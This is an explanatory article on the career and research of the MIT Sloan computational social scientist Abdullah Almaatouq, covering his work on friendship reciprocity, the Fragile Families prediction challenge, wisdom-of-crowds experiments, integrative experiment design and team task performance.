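# Abdullah Almaatouq: career and research on groups and human–AI collaboration

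## Education, early research and posts at MIT

Abdullah Almaatouq is a computational social scientist and an associate professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Computational social science is the study of social behaviour with large data sets, online experiments and computer models. Almaatouq applies it mainly to collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems or make judgements. MIT Sloan describes the groups he studies as ranging from teams and committees to crowds, markets and elections. Such groups often do better than their members would alone, but they sometimes fail badly, as in a market crash or the spread of a false rumour. In much of his research, Almaatouq tries to work out when to expect each outcome. More recently, he has studied the same question in people who work with AI systems.

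Almaatouq earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Southampton, in England, in May 2012 on a full scholarship from Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Education. That December they became a research specialist at the King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, the Saudi national research agency in Riyadh. They worked in its Center for Complex Engineering Systems until August 2019, according to Almaatouq's CV (2021). In 2014 the agency awarded them a full scholarship for master's and doctoral study.

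Almaatouq earned two master's degrees at MIT in June 2016. One was in media arts and sciences at the MIT Media Lab, advised by Alex "Sandy" Pentland, and the other was in computational science and engineering, advised by the engineer Olivier de Weck. Almaatouq then earned a PhD in computational science and engineering in June 2019. Pentland chaired the doctoral committee, which also included the sociologist Duncan Watts, the ecologist Serguei Saavedra and the engineer John Williams. MIT's record of the thesis lists only Pentland and Williams as advisers. In the thesis, *Towards stable principles of collective intelligence under an environment-dependent framework* (2019), Almaatouq argued that what makes a group judge well can change with the group's environment.

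### The Human Dynamics group

Almaatouq was a research assistant from September 2014 to June 2019 in the Media Lab's Human Dynamics group, which Pentland directed. Hardesty (2014) reported in *New book details a new theory of information propagation in various communities* that the group had used portable sensors and cellphone call records since 2001 to measure how people interact, at scales from a speed-dating session to a whole city. The article was about Pentland's book *Social Physics*, which combined this research into a general theory of how ideas spread.

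Such data are appealing because they do not depend on memory. Instead of asking employees whom they talk to, researchers can record it with badges that sense other badges nearby. One project in the MIT Media Lab's *Human Dynamics* group started from the observation that researchers had learned a lot about organisations from email, although the important communication is almost always face to face. Other projects tried to change behaviour as well as measure it, for instance by using peer pressure to get people to cooperate. The group also studied the privacy risks of collecting such data. In three months of credit card records without names, covering 1.1 million people, the places and times of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them.

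Almaatouq's early papers fit this programme fairly closely, covering spam accounts on Twitter, the use of call records to infer how people move around a city, and signs of unemployment in mobile phone data. From 2015 to 2018 Almaatouq was also a data science researcher at MIT Connection Science, a related research initiative, and taught a course on social physics in autumn 2016.

### Friendship and behaviour change

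Programmes that help people quit smoking or lose weight often pair each person with a "buddy", on the theory that friends influence one another. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (2016), Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues asked whether that influence depends on who considers whom a friend.

The researchers first surveyed 84 adults on a university course in applied management. Each participant scored every other participant from 0 ("I do not know this person") to 5 ("One of my best friends"), and then predicted the score they would get in return. A score of 3 or more counted as naming someone a friend. Participants expected 94% of the people they named as friends to name them back, but only 413 of the 775 ties in the network, or 53%, were mutual. Returned nominations come in twos and 413 is odd, so the figure must count pairs of people, which means the chance that any single nomination was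 returned was somewhat higher than 53%. The correlation was 0.95 between the scores people gave and the scores they expected, but 0.36 between the scores that the two sides of a tie actually gave. In five other friendship data sets, from American, European and Middle Eastern universities, between 34% and 53% of ties were mutual.

To see whether the direction of a friendship affects influence, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalyzed data from a fitness experiment that Pentland's group ran in late 2010. Participants carried phones that logged their physical activity, and earned money when activity rose. A control group saw only their own progress. A second group also saw the progress of two buddies, and a third was paid according to their buddies' progress instead of their own. The analysis covered the 76 people in the two buddy groups, and related each person's change in activity to the kinds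 of friendship they had with their buddies.

Mutual friendship had the largest effect, with a regression coefficient of 0.44 (standard error 0.16). When only the buddy considered the participant a friend, the coefficient was 0.31 (standard error 0.12). When only the participant considered the buddy a friend, it was 0.15 (standard error 0.13), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The reported closeness of the friendship added little. People therefore seem to respond more to those who consider them a friend than to those they consider a friend. The researchers suggest that people communicate differently with someone they consider a friend, at least when they have a financial stake in the result.

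This is a problem for buddy programmes, because a smoker asked to choose a supportive friend knows whom they consider a friend but not who considers them one, which is more useful to know. Almaatouq and colleagues therefore tried to infer the missing side from the structure of the network. The number of friends two people had in common was a good guide to whether their tie was mutual, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction of a one-sided tie was harder to infer. The difference in the two people's number of friends scored 0.61, and a model with ten network measures scored 0.75.

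The survey result is better supported than the result about influence because it recurs across several data sets. The fitness analysis covers only 76 people, whose friendships were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the pairs could explain some of the effect. The two one-sided coefficients differ by 0.16, only a little more than the standard error of either, which is weak evidence that direction matters. Headlines such as "Only half your friends actually like you" misreported the study. As The Conversation pointed out, the researchers never asked whether people liked each other. A pair also counted as one-sided if one person gave a 3 and the other a 2, so a one-sided pair did not necessarily involve a rejection.

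### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 Almaatouq led a team from the Human Dynamics group in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children and their families would fare. The data came from a study of thousands of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000, with follow-up interviews when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Contestants received almost all the data up to age 9, with 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction, the household's material hardship, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers, based at Princeton University, released these outcomes for half of the families so that contestants could train their models, and kept the rest for scoring.

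The main technical difficulty was that there were far more variables than families to learn from, so a model could easily find patterns that fit the training cases by accident and failed on new ones. Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2018) describe how the MIT team dealt with this in *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*. The team first dropped variables that hardly varied or were mostly missing, which left 5,168. They then turned each possible answer to a multiple-choice question into its own yes-or-no variable, which brought the number back up to almost 25,000. They included refusals to answer, since a refusal may itself be informative. For most of their models, they then used two standard statistical filters to keep only the variables that carried information about the outcome.

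Four members built prediction models in parallel. One was a linear model that penalises complexity, and three used large collections of decision trees. The team's final entry was a weighted average of the models' predictions. For each outcome, the best model so far had a weight of one half, the second-best a third and the third-best a sixth. Rigobon and colleagues acknowledge that none of these techniques was new.

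The team came first for grades, grit and job loss. According to MIT News' *Media Lab team tops Fragile Families Challenge*, it was the only team to win more than one category, and the challenge drew some 3,000 submissions. Matthew Salganik, a Princeton sociologist and one of the organisers, called the performance "amazing" at the time.

It was amazing only relative to the competition. The organisers' own paper, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, scored all 160 teams against a very low bar, which was to predict the training average for every family:

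$$R^2_{\text{holdout}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{training}})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the actual outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar{y}_{\text{training}}$ is the average outcome in the training data. The sums run over families whose outcomes no contestant had seen. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no more accurate than the training average score 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including grit and job loss, which were two of the MIT team's three wins.

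Salganik and colleagues also built a simple benchmark with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The winning entries did only slightly better than this benchmark, and many others did worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth. Combining them did not substantially improve accuracy, because averaging cancels only errors that differ between predictions.

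The paper, whose many co-authors include Almaatouq and Watts, concludes that there are practical limits to predicting life outcomes in some settings. More than 750 journal articles had used the Fragile Families data, and the result raises the question of what kind of understanding they provide. Social scientists may understand less than they think, or prediction may be a poor test of understanding, since researchers can establish a cause or describe an inequality without being able to forecast any one person's life. Current theories may also be correct but incomplete, because they do not explain why such outcomes should be hard to predict. Sara McLanahan, a co-organiser, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role or the theories "are missing some important variables". The paper advises governments to check that a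 complex model beats a simple one before using it in child protection or criminal justice.

The contest covers six outcomes in one study, and predictability may well differ elsewhere. Within that study, though, the low scores are hard to blame on any one team's methods. Some of the organisers have since looked beyond the data for the reasons. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth.

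### Posts at MIT Sloan

In 2017 the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, gave Almaatouq $8,000 to run an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. In the summer of 2018 they interned at Microsoft Research in New York and helped design a "virtual lab" for large online experiments, according to MIT Sloan's introduction of its new faculty members.

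MIT Sloan appointed Almaatouq assistant professor of information technology in 2019, the year they received their PhD. In 2021 Almaatouq took up the Douglas Drane career development chair and was a visiting scholar at both the Knowledge Lab in the University of Chicago's sociology department and the Computational Social Science Lab at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. The two collaborations that have shaped Almaatouq's later research both received grants in this period. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded Almaatouq and Watts in 2020 to scale up experiments in the social sciences. In 2021 the Toyota Research Institute funded Almaatouq, Thomas Malone of MIT Sloan and the roboticist Daniela Rus for work on groups made up of people and computers.

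By April 2026, MIT Sloan was describing Almaatouq as an associate professor, as in *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). The full title is Douglas Drane Career Development Associate Professor in Information Technology and Management. Almaatouq also belongs to MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, Center for Computational Engineering, and Connection Science. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026), a paper on team research, also lists Almaatouq's affiliation with the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society.

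In their first years at Sloan, Almaatouq taught a doctoral seminar in computational social science and a project course on analytics and machine learning. Almaatouq now teaches the Analytics Lab, or A-Lab, with Sinan Aral, a Sloan management professor. Students in the lab work on problems from outside organisations. One team worked with the Boston Public Health Commission on a model to forecast demand for public health services from data such as weather, unemployment and rents.

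## Doctoral research on when groups judge well

### The wisdom of crowds

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency for an average of many people's estimates to be more accurate than most individual estimates. In the standard example, people at a country fair competed to guess the weight of an ox, and Francis Galton found that their median guess was very close to the true weight (retold in Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025, *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*).

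Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and five people guess 60, 80, 90, 120 and 150. Each guess is off by at least 10, but the average is exactly 100, because the errors cancel. Now suppose the person who guessed 150 sounds confident, and the other four each move halfway towards that number. The guesses become 105, 115, 120, 135 and 150. All five are now too high, so the errors no longer cancel and the average rises to 125.

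Copying is not always harmful, though. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically Mediating Communication to Enhance Collective Decision-making in Online Social Networks*, explain why with Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem:

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ estimates and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity (variance) of their estimates. In the example, that is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 before the copying and 875 − 250 = 625 after it. The members became slightly more accurate on average, but their diversity fell by three quarters, so the group's average got worse. Copying improves a group's average only when it reduces the members' average squared error by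 more than it reduces their diversity.

### The argument of the thesis

In some experiments on real groups, social influence made people's errors more alike and the group less accurate, while in others it made the group more accurate. *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020) lists about ten explanations that researchers have proposed for the difference, including the position of well-informed people in the network, members' confidence, the spread of skills, and diversity of judgement. The studies it cites have conflicting findings even on diversity.

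In the 2019 thesis, Almaatouq argued that such conflicts come partly from how researchers pose the question. They usually take one attribute of a group, such as its diversity or the shape of its network, and measure how well that attribute alone explains the group's accuracy. But an attribute's effect may depend on the group's environment, such as the task or who has good information, so two sound studies in different environments can reach opposite conclusions about the same attribute. Almaatouq called this an "incoherency problem". More studies of the same kind would not solve it, since each would only add a result from one more environment. A theory of collective intelligence therefore has to include how the environment affects whether an attribute helps.

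In simulations for *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018), which Almaatouq co-wrote, averaging independent estimates beat group discussion when the members had similar skills. A researcher who studied only such groups might conclude that discussion is generally a bad idea.

The argument holds only if environments change the effects. Conflicting findings alone do not establish this, because they could also come from chance or from researchers using one word, such as "influence", for different things. Even if the effects do depend on the environment, that explains little until someone can identify which features of it matter. Almaatouq's papers from this period address this question for particular cases.

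### Networks that people can rewire

In most experiments on crowds, the researchers decide who sees whose answers. In ordinary life, people choose whom to listen to and can stop listening to someone who is often wrong. Almaatouq, Pentland and other colleagues tested whether this freedom makes groups more accurate. They posted an early version of this work, *The Wisdom of the Network*, in 2018, a year before the thesis.

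The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and put them in groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, participants looked at a scatter plot and guessed the correlation between its two variables, with prizes for accuracy. Everyone in a group saw plots with the same true correlation, but some plots were harder to read because they had fewer points, outliers or a curved pattern. Participants did not know the quality of their own plot or anyone else's. Each person's plot quality stayed the same for ten rounds, then the researchers reshuffled it so that any group that had learned whom to trust had to learn again.

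The first experiment had 719 participants and three conditions. Some people worked alone, some saw the answers of three randomly chosen group members who stayed the same throughout, and some chose up to three people to follow and could choose again after every round. All received feedback on performance. The second experiment, with 702 participants, let everyone in a network choose whom to follow and varied the feedback instead. Some saw no scores, some saw only their own, and some saw everyone's. Other participants worked alone without feedback. In every network condition, people made a private guess before seeing anyone else's and could then revise it.

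Networked groups did better than equally large sets of people working alone. The table shows how much each further change reduced error over all 20 rounds and in rounds 6–10 and 16–20, after groups had time to adapt.

| Comparison | Individual error, all rounds | Group error, all rounds | Individual error, adapted rounds | Group error, adapted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable network vs fixed network | −17% | −18% | −36% | −40% |
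| Own scores vs no scores | −7% | −11% | −21% | −29% |
| Everyone's scores vs own scores | −20% | −16% | −32% | −29% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 7% and the 11%. A stricter test is the group advantage, which compares an interacting group's performance with that of the best person in a comparable set of people working alone. In the adapted rounds, the average of a changeable network had 16% lower error than the best performer among people who worked alone with feedback.

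Part of the explanation is that people switched to following more accurate peers. When everyone's scores were visible, the correlation between a person's score and number of followers was 0.62, compared with 0.3 when people saw only their own scores and 0.2 when they saw none. Over the rounds, people with good plots gained followers, so their guesses counted for more. After the reshuffle, the network spread out slightly while people looked for new peers to follow.

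Following the best member cannot explain how a group beats that member, so Almaatouq and colleagues also looked at confidence. They measured it by how far people moved towards their peers. Someone who first guesses 0.8, sees peers averaging 0.6 and settles on 0.7 gives their own guess a weight of one half. People gave their own guesses more weight when those guesses were accurate. Even the best performer is sometimes wrong, and can then gain by moving towards their peers. The researchers found no sign that people in networks had become better at reading the plots, since their private first guesses were about as accurate as those of people working alone.

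This is good evidence that choice and feedback help with this task, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random. The evidence for the two mechanisms is weaker, as it consists mostly of correlations within the conditions. The best condition gave people exact scores for every peer after every round, which few committees have. As the researchers added noise to the feedback in a simulation, the benefit shrank until the networks did no better than a simple average. They also warn that even small changes in incentives or task framing could change the result.

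### First estimates and social influence

In a second project, on the shape of the network, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) asked when a group benefits from one person having more influence than the rest (*When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*). Earlier theory suggested that it never does, but assumed that people's first estimates centre on the truth. In practice, when people estimate a positive number, most guesses are low and a few are enormous.

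In their model, the group's estimate after people have influenced one another is

$$a(\omega) = \omega x_1 + (1-\omega)\bar{x}$$

where $x_1$ is the first estimate of the most influential person, $\bar{x}$ is the average of all first estimates, and $\omega$ runs from 0 (everyone counts equally) to 1 (only that person counts). If people sit in a ring and listen equally to themselves and their two neighbours, $\omega$ is 0. If everyone listens to one central person as much as to themselves, and that person listens to everyone equally, $\omega$ is about one third in a large group.

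Influence can help when the average starts out wrong. If the person who guessed 150 sweets had guessed 400 instead, the average would be 150, which is 50 too high. Suppose the other four people again move halfway towards one person, so that $\omega$ is one half. If that person guessed 60, 80, 90 or 120, the average falls to 105, 115, 120 or 135 respectively. It gets worse, rising to 275, only if they follow the person who guessed 400. A leader picked at random therefore improves the average four times out of five. With the original guesses, any leader would have made the average worse, because it was already right.

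The researchers then reanalysed four published experiments, with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks such as trivia questions and political facts. For each task, they calculated whether a long-tailed distribution or a bell curve fitted the first estimates better. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) report in the final version, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, that groups were more likely to improve after interacting when the estimates had a long tail. Groups that interacted had lower error than groups that did not when a long tail fitted better, but higher error when a bell curve did.

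The researchers treated all groups that did not interact as decentralised and all groups that did as centralised, reasoning that some members will always be more talkative, persuasive or stubborn than others. The data are therefore better evidence about when influence helps than about which network shape is best.

The answer also depends on how one measures error, as the researchers acknowledge. In the example with the guess of 400, a randomly chosen leader usually reduces the group's error, but one possible leader increases it so much that the average error stays at 50 and the average squared error rises from 2,500 to 6,500. A randomly chosen leader can never lower the average squared error in this model, because giving one person extra weight makes the group's estimate more variable without making it less biased. A group that mainly wants to avoid large mistakes should therefore keep influence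 equal. If someone can collect the first estimates, the group may not need influence at all. The median of the five guesses is 90, which is closer to the truth than the group would get under four of the five possible leaders.

### Discussion or numbers only

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, applied the same idea to an older dispute about whether groups estimate better when they talk or when they only exchange numbers. They reasoned that in a discussion one talkative or persuasive person can sway the rest, even if everyone is in the same room. If such people are no more accurate than others, discussion should help when the truth and most first estimates are on the same side of the group's average, because the dominant person will then probably pull the average toward the truth.

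They tested this in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. Each of 200 groups of 20 people estimated one quantity, such as the auction price of a Van Gogh drawing. Half of the groups chatted for three minutes, and the other half saw one another's estimates over several rounds. Neither format was better overall, but discussion improved the average estimate in 69% of groups when most people were on the side of the truth, and in 40% when most were on the wrong side. For groups that exchanged only numbers, the figures were 49% and 44%.

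Discussion was also more likely to help when the most talkative person's first estimate was on the side of the truth. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. The evidence that unequal participation itself strengthens the effect is weak. The planned test was significant in data from an earlier experiment, but it left out members who never spoke, and the result was not significant after this was corrected. The new experiment's direct comparisons of the two formats were not significant either.

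Nobody can tell which side of the average the truth is on without knowing the answer, so the result is more useful for explaining past disagreements than for guiding a committee. Becker and colleagues suggest getting everyone to participate equally, which limits the risk from a dominant speaker. They studied anonymous strangers, and expect status and group norms to make influence even more unequal in real organisations.

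All of this research judges a group mainly by its average estimate, which is not always what matters. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed 2,236 trials from six sets of experiments, including the one on discussion. People's estimates became more alike in 90% of the trials. Whatever the form of communication, individuals' estimates were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. People who will decide separately may therefore benefit from talking first, even when it makes the group's average less accurate.

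### Rewiring by algorithm

If the best network depends on people's first estimates, software could in principle arrange that network. Burton and colleagues tried this with 704 people in 44 online groups, who estimated the probability of ten events, such as bitcoin trading below $30,000 on a given day. The network stayed fixed in some groups, while in others one of three algorithms changed who saw whose forecasts. The first algorithm showed an extreme forecast from the side the group favoured to people at the opposite extreme. The second shielded the most extreme forecasters on both sides from influence and showed their forecasts to people in the middle. The third paired people so that nobody had the same partner twice.

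In the preregistered comparison, none of the algorithms made groups significantly more accurate than a fixed network did. The second algorithm did better in an unplanned analysis of how much each group changed (p = 0.044), but the effect was not significant under two other measures of error. The participants may have had little knowledge to share, since only 228 of the 440 group forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

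Burton and colleagues suggest that the second algorithm did best because the first forecasts were not skewed, which would fit the earlier work on first estimates. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs its own test. The thesis's whole approach has the same problem, because a theory that makes everything depend on the environment can fit almost any result unless researchers specify in advance what the environment should change.

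## Work with Duncan Watts on experiments that vary many conditions

Much of Almaatouq's work with Duncan Watts aims to develop theories that predict results in untested conditions. Watts studied physics and applied mechanics before turning to sociology, and directs the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania. He served on Almaatouq's doctoral committee, then became a regular co-author and shared the 2020 grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

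### Task complexity

Groups may have more to offer on complex tasks, where members can divide the work, but members also have more to disagree about. Testing which effect is larger is hard because complex tasks usually differ from simple ones in many other ways. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) therefore used a single task with adjustable complexity. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and participants sought the highest total while obeying rules, for example that two particular students could not share. An easy problem had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers ranked the problems by how long a computer program took to find the best solution.

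In the first phase, 1,200 people each solved five problems alone. In the second, 828 of them solved five more, ranging from very simple to very complex, with a limit of ten minutes each. The researchers randomly assigned 237 people to work alone and the rest to 197 groups of three, whose members could chat and move different students at the same time. To measure group advantage, they used first-phase results to identify the best person in each comparison set of three, much as a manager would have to rely on past performance.

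Whether groups had an advantage depended on the measure as well as the task. Their solutions were better than a randomly chosen person's but slightly worse than the highest scorer's. They were as fast as the fastest individuals only on the most complex problems. Groups beat the best individuals only on efficiency (score divided by time), and only when the problem was complex enough; on simple problems they were considerably less efficient.

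The researchers recorded every move, so they could see how groups and individuals spent their time. Groups kept searching for longer than individuals after finding their best solution, and took longer to submit an answer. These delays were about the same at every level of complexity, but groups saved more time finding their best solution as the problems got harder. About 14% of the time, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. In MIT Sloan's *When two heads aren't better than one*, Almaatouq suggested putting one person in charge of the final decision and saving earlier solutions so that a team can go back to them.

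Efficiency here accounts for elapsed time but not for the number of people working. A group of three that is slightly more efficient than one expert still uses far more labour, so the advantage matters mainly when meeting a deadline is more important than keeping labour costs down.

A later study, *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite result. In it, 85 people, mostly students, worked on similar room problems, and group members could see and hear one another instead of typing. Groups did better than individuals on the simple problems and worse on the complex ones. This is weak evidence against the earlier finding, since there were only seven groups of three at each level of complexity, and even the complex problems had only eight students to assign to rooms. But it raises the possibility that the effect of complexity depends on how people communicate.

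### The argument for integrative experiments

The usual next step would be a third study that varies the form of communication. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argues that social scientists rarely build reliable knowledge this way. The title comes from the cognitive scientist Allen Newell, who complained in 1973 that experimental psychologists kept asking nature yes-or-no questions and never put the answers together.

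In a typical experiment, researchers vary one or two factors that their theory mentions and hold everything else constant. An experiment on teams might have one task, one group size, one time limit and one rate of pay. Theories in social science are seldom precise enough to establish that these choices make no difference. Conflicting results from different laboratories are therefore hard to reconcile, as Almaatouq had already argued in the thesis.

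Larger samples and replications make each finding more reliable, but they don't show how the findings fit together. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, can account for differences between those studies only if researchers can describe the differences in the same terms. The original researchers rarely planned for that.

Researchers begin an integrative experiment by listing all the factors that might matter, drawing on existing theories, earlier studies and practical experience. Each factor is one dimension of a "design space", and every possible experiment is a point in that space. For research on groups, Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that the space could have more than 50 dimensions.

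Researchers then have to choose which points to test, because they cannot test them all. If every factor had only two settings, eight factors would allow $2^8 = 256$ experiments, 20 would allow over a million and 30 over a billion. Researchers can choose at random, or use an algorithm that uses the results so far to pick the conditions likely to be most informative. They then fit a model that predicts the result from an experiment's position in the space, test it on conditions they did not use to build it, and revise it. They can drop a factor that never matters, while systematically different results at the same point suggest that a factor is missing.

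### Objections

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries by other researchers and a response by Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024). Most commentators agreed that there was a problem, but a few did not. Kellen and colleagues pointed to research on human memory, where they think one-factor experiments have produced a consistent body of knowledge. Almaatouq and colleagues replied that memory researchers benefit from sharing standard tasks, and that even they do not expect any current theory to explain all their findings. This is a partial concession, since agreeing on a few standard tasks takes much less work than mapping a large space.

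Another critic, Baron, argued that such experiments are meant to show that an effect exists, not how general it is. Almaatouq and his coauthors replied that almost any plausible cause has some effect under some conditions, so showing that the effect exists adds little. People usually need to know how large the effect is and when it occurs.

Choosing the dimensions is a harder problem. Olsson and Galesic warned that taking them from past studies would also import those researchers' assumptions. Primbs and colleagues noted that anyone who disliked a result could dismiss it by naming a factor the researchers had left out. Dubova, Sloman, Andrew, Nassar and Musslick said the approach risked being "prematurely exploitative", meaning that researchers might focus on a known set of options when they should still be looking for better experiments and theories.

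Almaatouq and colleagues answered that researchers can add or remove dimensions as they learn, and that one-factor studies also leave out factors. Both points are fair, but an integrative experiment is much more expensive, so leaving out an important factor wastes more money.

*The future of experimental design*, another of the commentaries, argues that results from a narrow sample of people may not apply to anyone else, however many conditions the researchers test.

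Mandel was more pessimistic, objecting that so many causes may interact in social life that a result from one situation reveals nothing about another, or even about the same situation later. Almaatouq and colleagues accepted that this could be true in some fields, and said that integrative experiments would be a good way to find out. If a model cannot predict results in new conditions after researchers have tested hundreds of others, that is evidence that the field has few general patterns.

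### Empirica

Experiments on groups are difficult to run online because several people have to be present at once and see one another's actions as they happen. Almaatouq, Watts and colleagues developed Empirica, free and open-source software that handles this. Researchers can use it to run many versions of the same experiment, for instance by turning a chat window on or off or changing the number of players. Almaatouq and Watts used it for the two large experiments they published with colleagues in 2026.

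### The Task Space

One of those experiments again examined when groups outperform individuals. Researchers usually sort team tasks into broad types, such as generating ideas or finding a correct answer, but different systems sort the same tasks differently. For example, one well-known system puts a crossword and an algebra problem in the same type, while another separates them. Hu and colleagues replaced the types with the Task Space, which describes each task on 24 dimensions, including whether it has a verifiable answer, how much creative thinking it needs and whether people can usefully divide it into parts.

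The researchers collected 102 tasks from published studies. They trained 121 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate the tasks on 23 of the dimensions, and rated the tasks on the last dimension themselves. Each task had a score between 0 and 1 on every dimension, so the researchers could calculate how similar any two tasks were. The University of Pennsylvania hosts the ratings online, so other researchers can use them to choose a varied set of tasks or a set of very similar ones.

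Hu and colleagues chose 20 varied tasks and made low-, medium- and high-complexity versions of each. They assigned 1,231 participants to work alone, in groups of three or in groups of six, which gave 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 conditions. They compared each group with the best individual and with a randomly chosen one.

Groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. They beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the group conditions, but the best individual in only 26%. A researcher who studied only word construction would have concluded that groups outperform even their best members. One who studied only typing would have found that groups beat the average person but not the best, and one who studied only Whac-a-Mole would have found no advantage. Groups' advantage over a random individual grew with complexity in the room-assignment task, as in the 2021 study, but shrank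 with complexity in Whac-a-Mole.

The researchers then trained a statistical model on 15 of the tasks and used it to predict group advantage on the other five. Group advantage is the group's score divided by the best individual's, so 1 means a tie. The model's typical error was 0.28. A model that used one of the most influential sets of task types had a typical error of 0.37, no better than ignoring the task altogether. The improvement is clear, but with an error of 0.28, a group predicted to tie with the best individual could still clearly win or lose.

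The most useful predictor was whether people could show that an answer to the task was correct, and groups had the advantage when they could. Creative tasks also favoured groups on average, but much depended on whether the members could check their ideas. Anyone can confirm that a word is real, so groups did well at constructing words. Groups writing advertisements had no such check, so they spent time arguing about which was best. MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026) oversimplifies the result by reporting that individuals tended to do better on more creative work.

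A group that beats the best individual is not always worthwhile. Groups asked to think of ways to categorise food came up with about 1.6 times as many as the best individual, but three people who worked separately and pooled their ideas might well have come up with more.

The researchers estimated the predictions' margins of error by resampling results from the same five test tasks, so those margins do not show how much the accuracy would vary with another five. They assigned people to tasks but did not vary a task's features one by one, so the features that the model links to group advantage do not necessarily cause it. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* (2026) makes the general point that patterns learned for prediction may fail when conditions change. All 20 tasks were short laboratory exercises that needed little training, unlike most jobs.

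Almaatouq told MIT Sloan that managers should not assume a finding about one task applies to another just because the two seem similar. They can instead map the tasks in their own organisation and test teams on those. Almaatouq said the paper offers a method "rather than a fixed set of answers".

### Punishment in public goods games

The other experiment studied cooperation with a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and the experimenter doubles whatever is in the fund and divides it equally. If all four contribute everything, the fund grows from 40 to 80 and each player gets 20. If one player keeps their coins, the fund grows from 30 to 60 and everyone gets 15, which leaves the free rider with 25. Players get back only half a coin for each coin they contribute, so each does best by contributing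 nothing. But if nobody contributes, they all end up with 10.

In some versions, players can pay to punish one another. If one contributor spends 2 coins to take 6 from the free rider, the free rider ends up with 19, less than the 20 they would have had by contributing. The punishment also reduces the group's total from 70 coins to 62. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group gains 10 coins a round and soon recovers the loss, but it may never recover if players have to keep punishing one another.

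Researchers have written more than 2,500 papers on punishment in these games without settling when it makes groups better off, according to MIT Sloan. Mohammed Alsobay, who was a doctoral student at MIT Sloan, David Rand, a cooperation researcher now at Cornell University, and colleagues studied this question in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026). They varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. The features included the number of players and rounds, whether players could chat, and the cost and strength of punishment. Each game with punishment had a matching game without it.

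The preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), describes two waves. The first covered 320 conditions, with one game in each, to explore as much of the space as possible. The second covered 40 new conditions, in 20 matched pairs, with 8 to 12 games in each. The researchers measured welfare on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. The group in the example scores 0.75 before the punishment and 0.55 after.

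Punishment increased contributions in both waves, from 73% to 80% of players' money in the first and from 74% to 82% in the second. But average welfare fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although the second drop was not quite statistically significant. The effect on welfare varied widely between settings, from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

The 43% gain comes from the first wave, where each condition had only one game, so the researchers had to pool similar conditions. In the more precise second wave, the largest gain was 29% and the largest loss was again 44%. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings account for only about a third of the variation in the effect, and chance accounts for the rest. The most extreme results are therefore probably exaggerated, though there is fairly good evidence that the effect varies.

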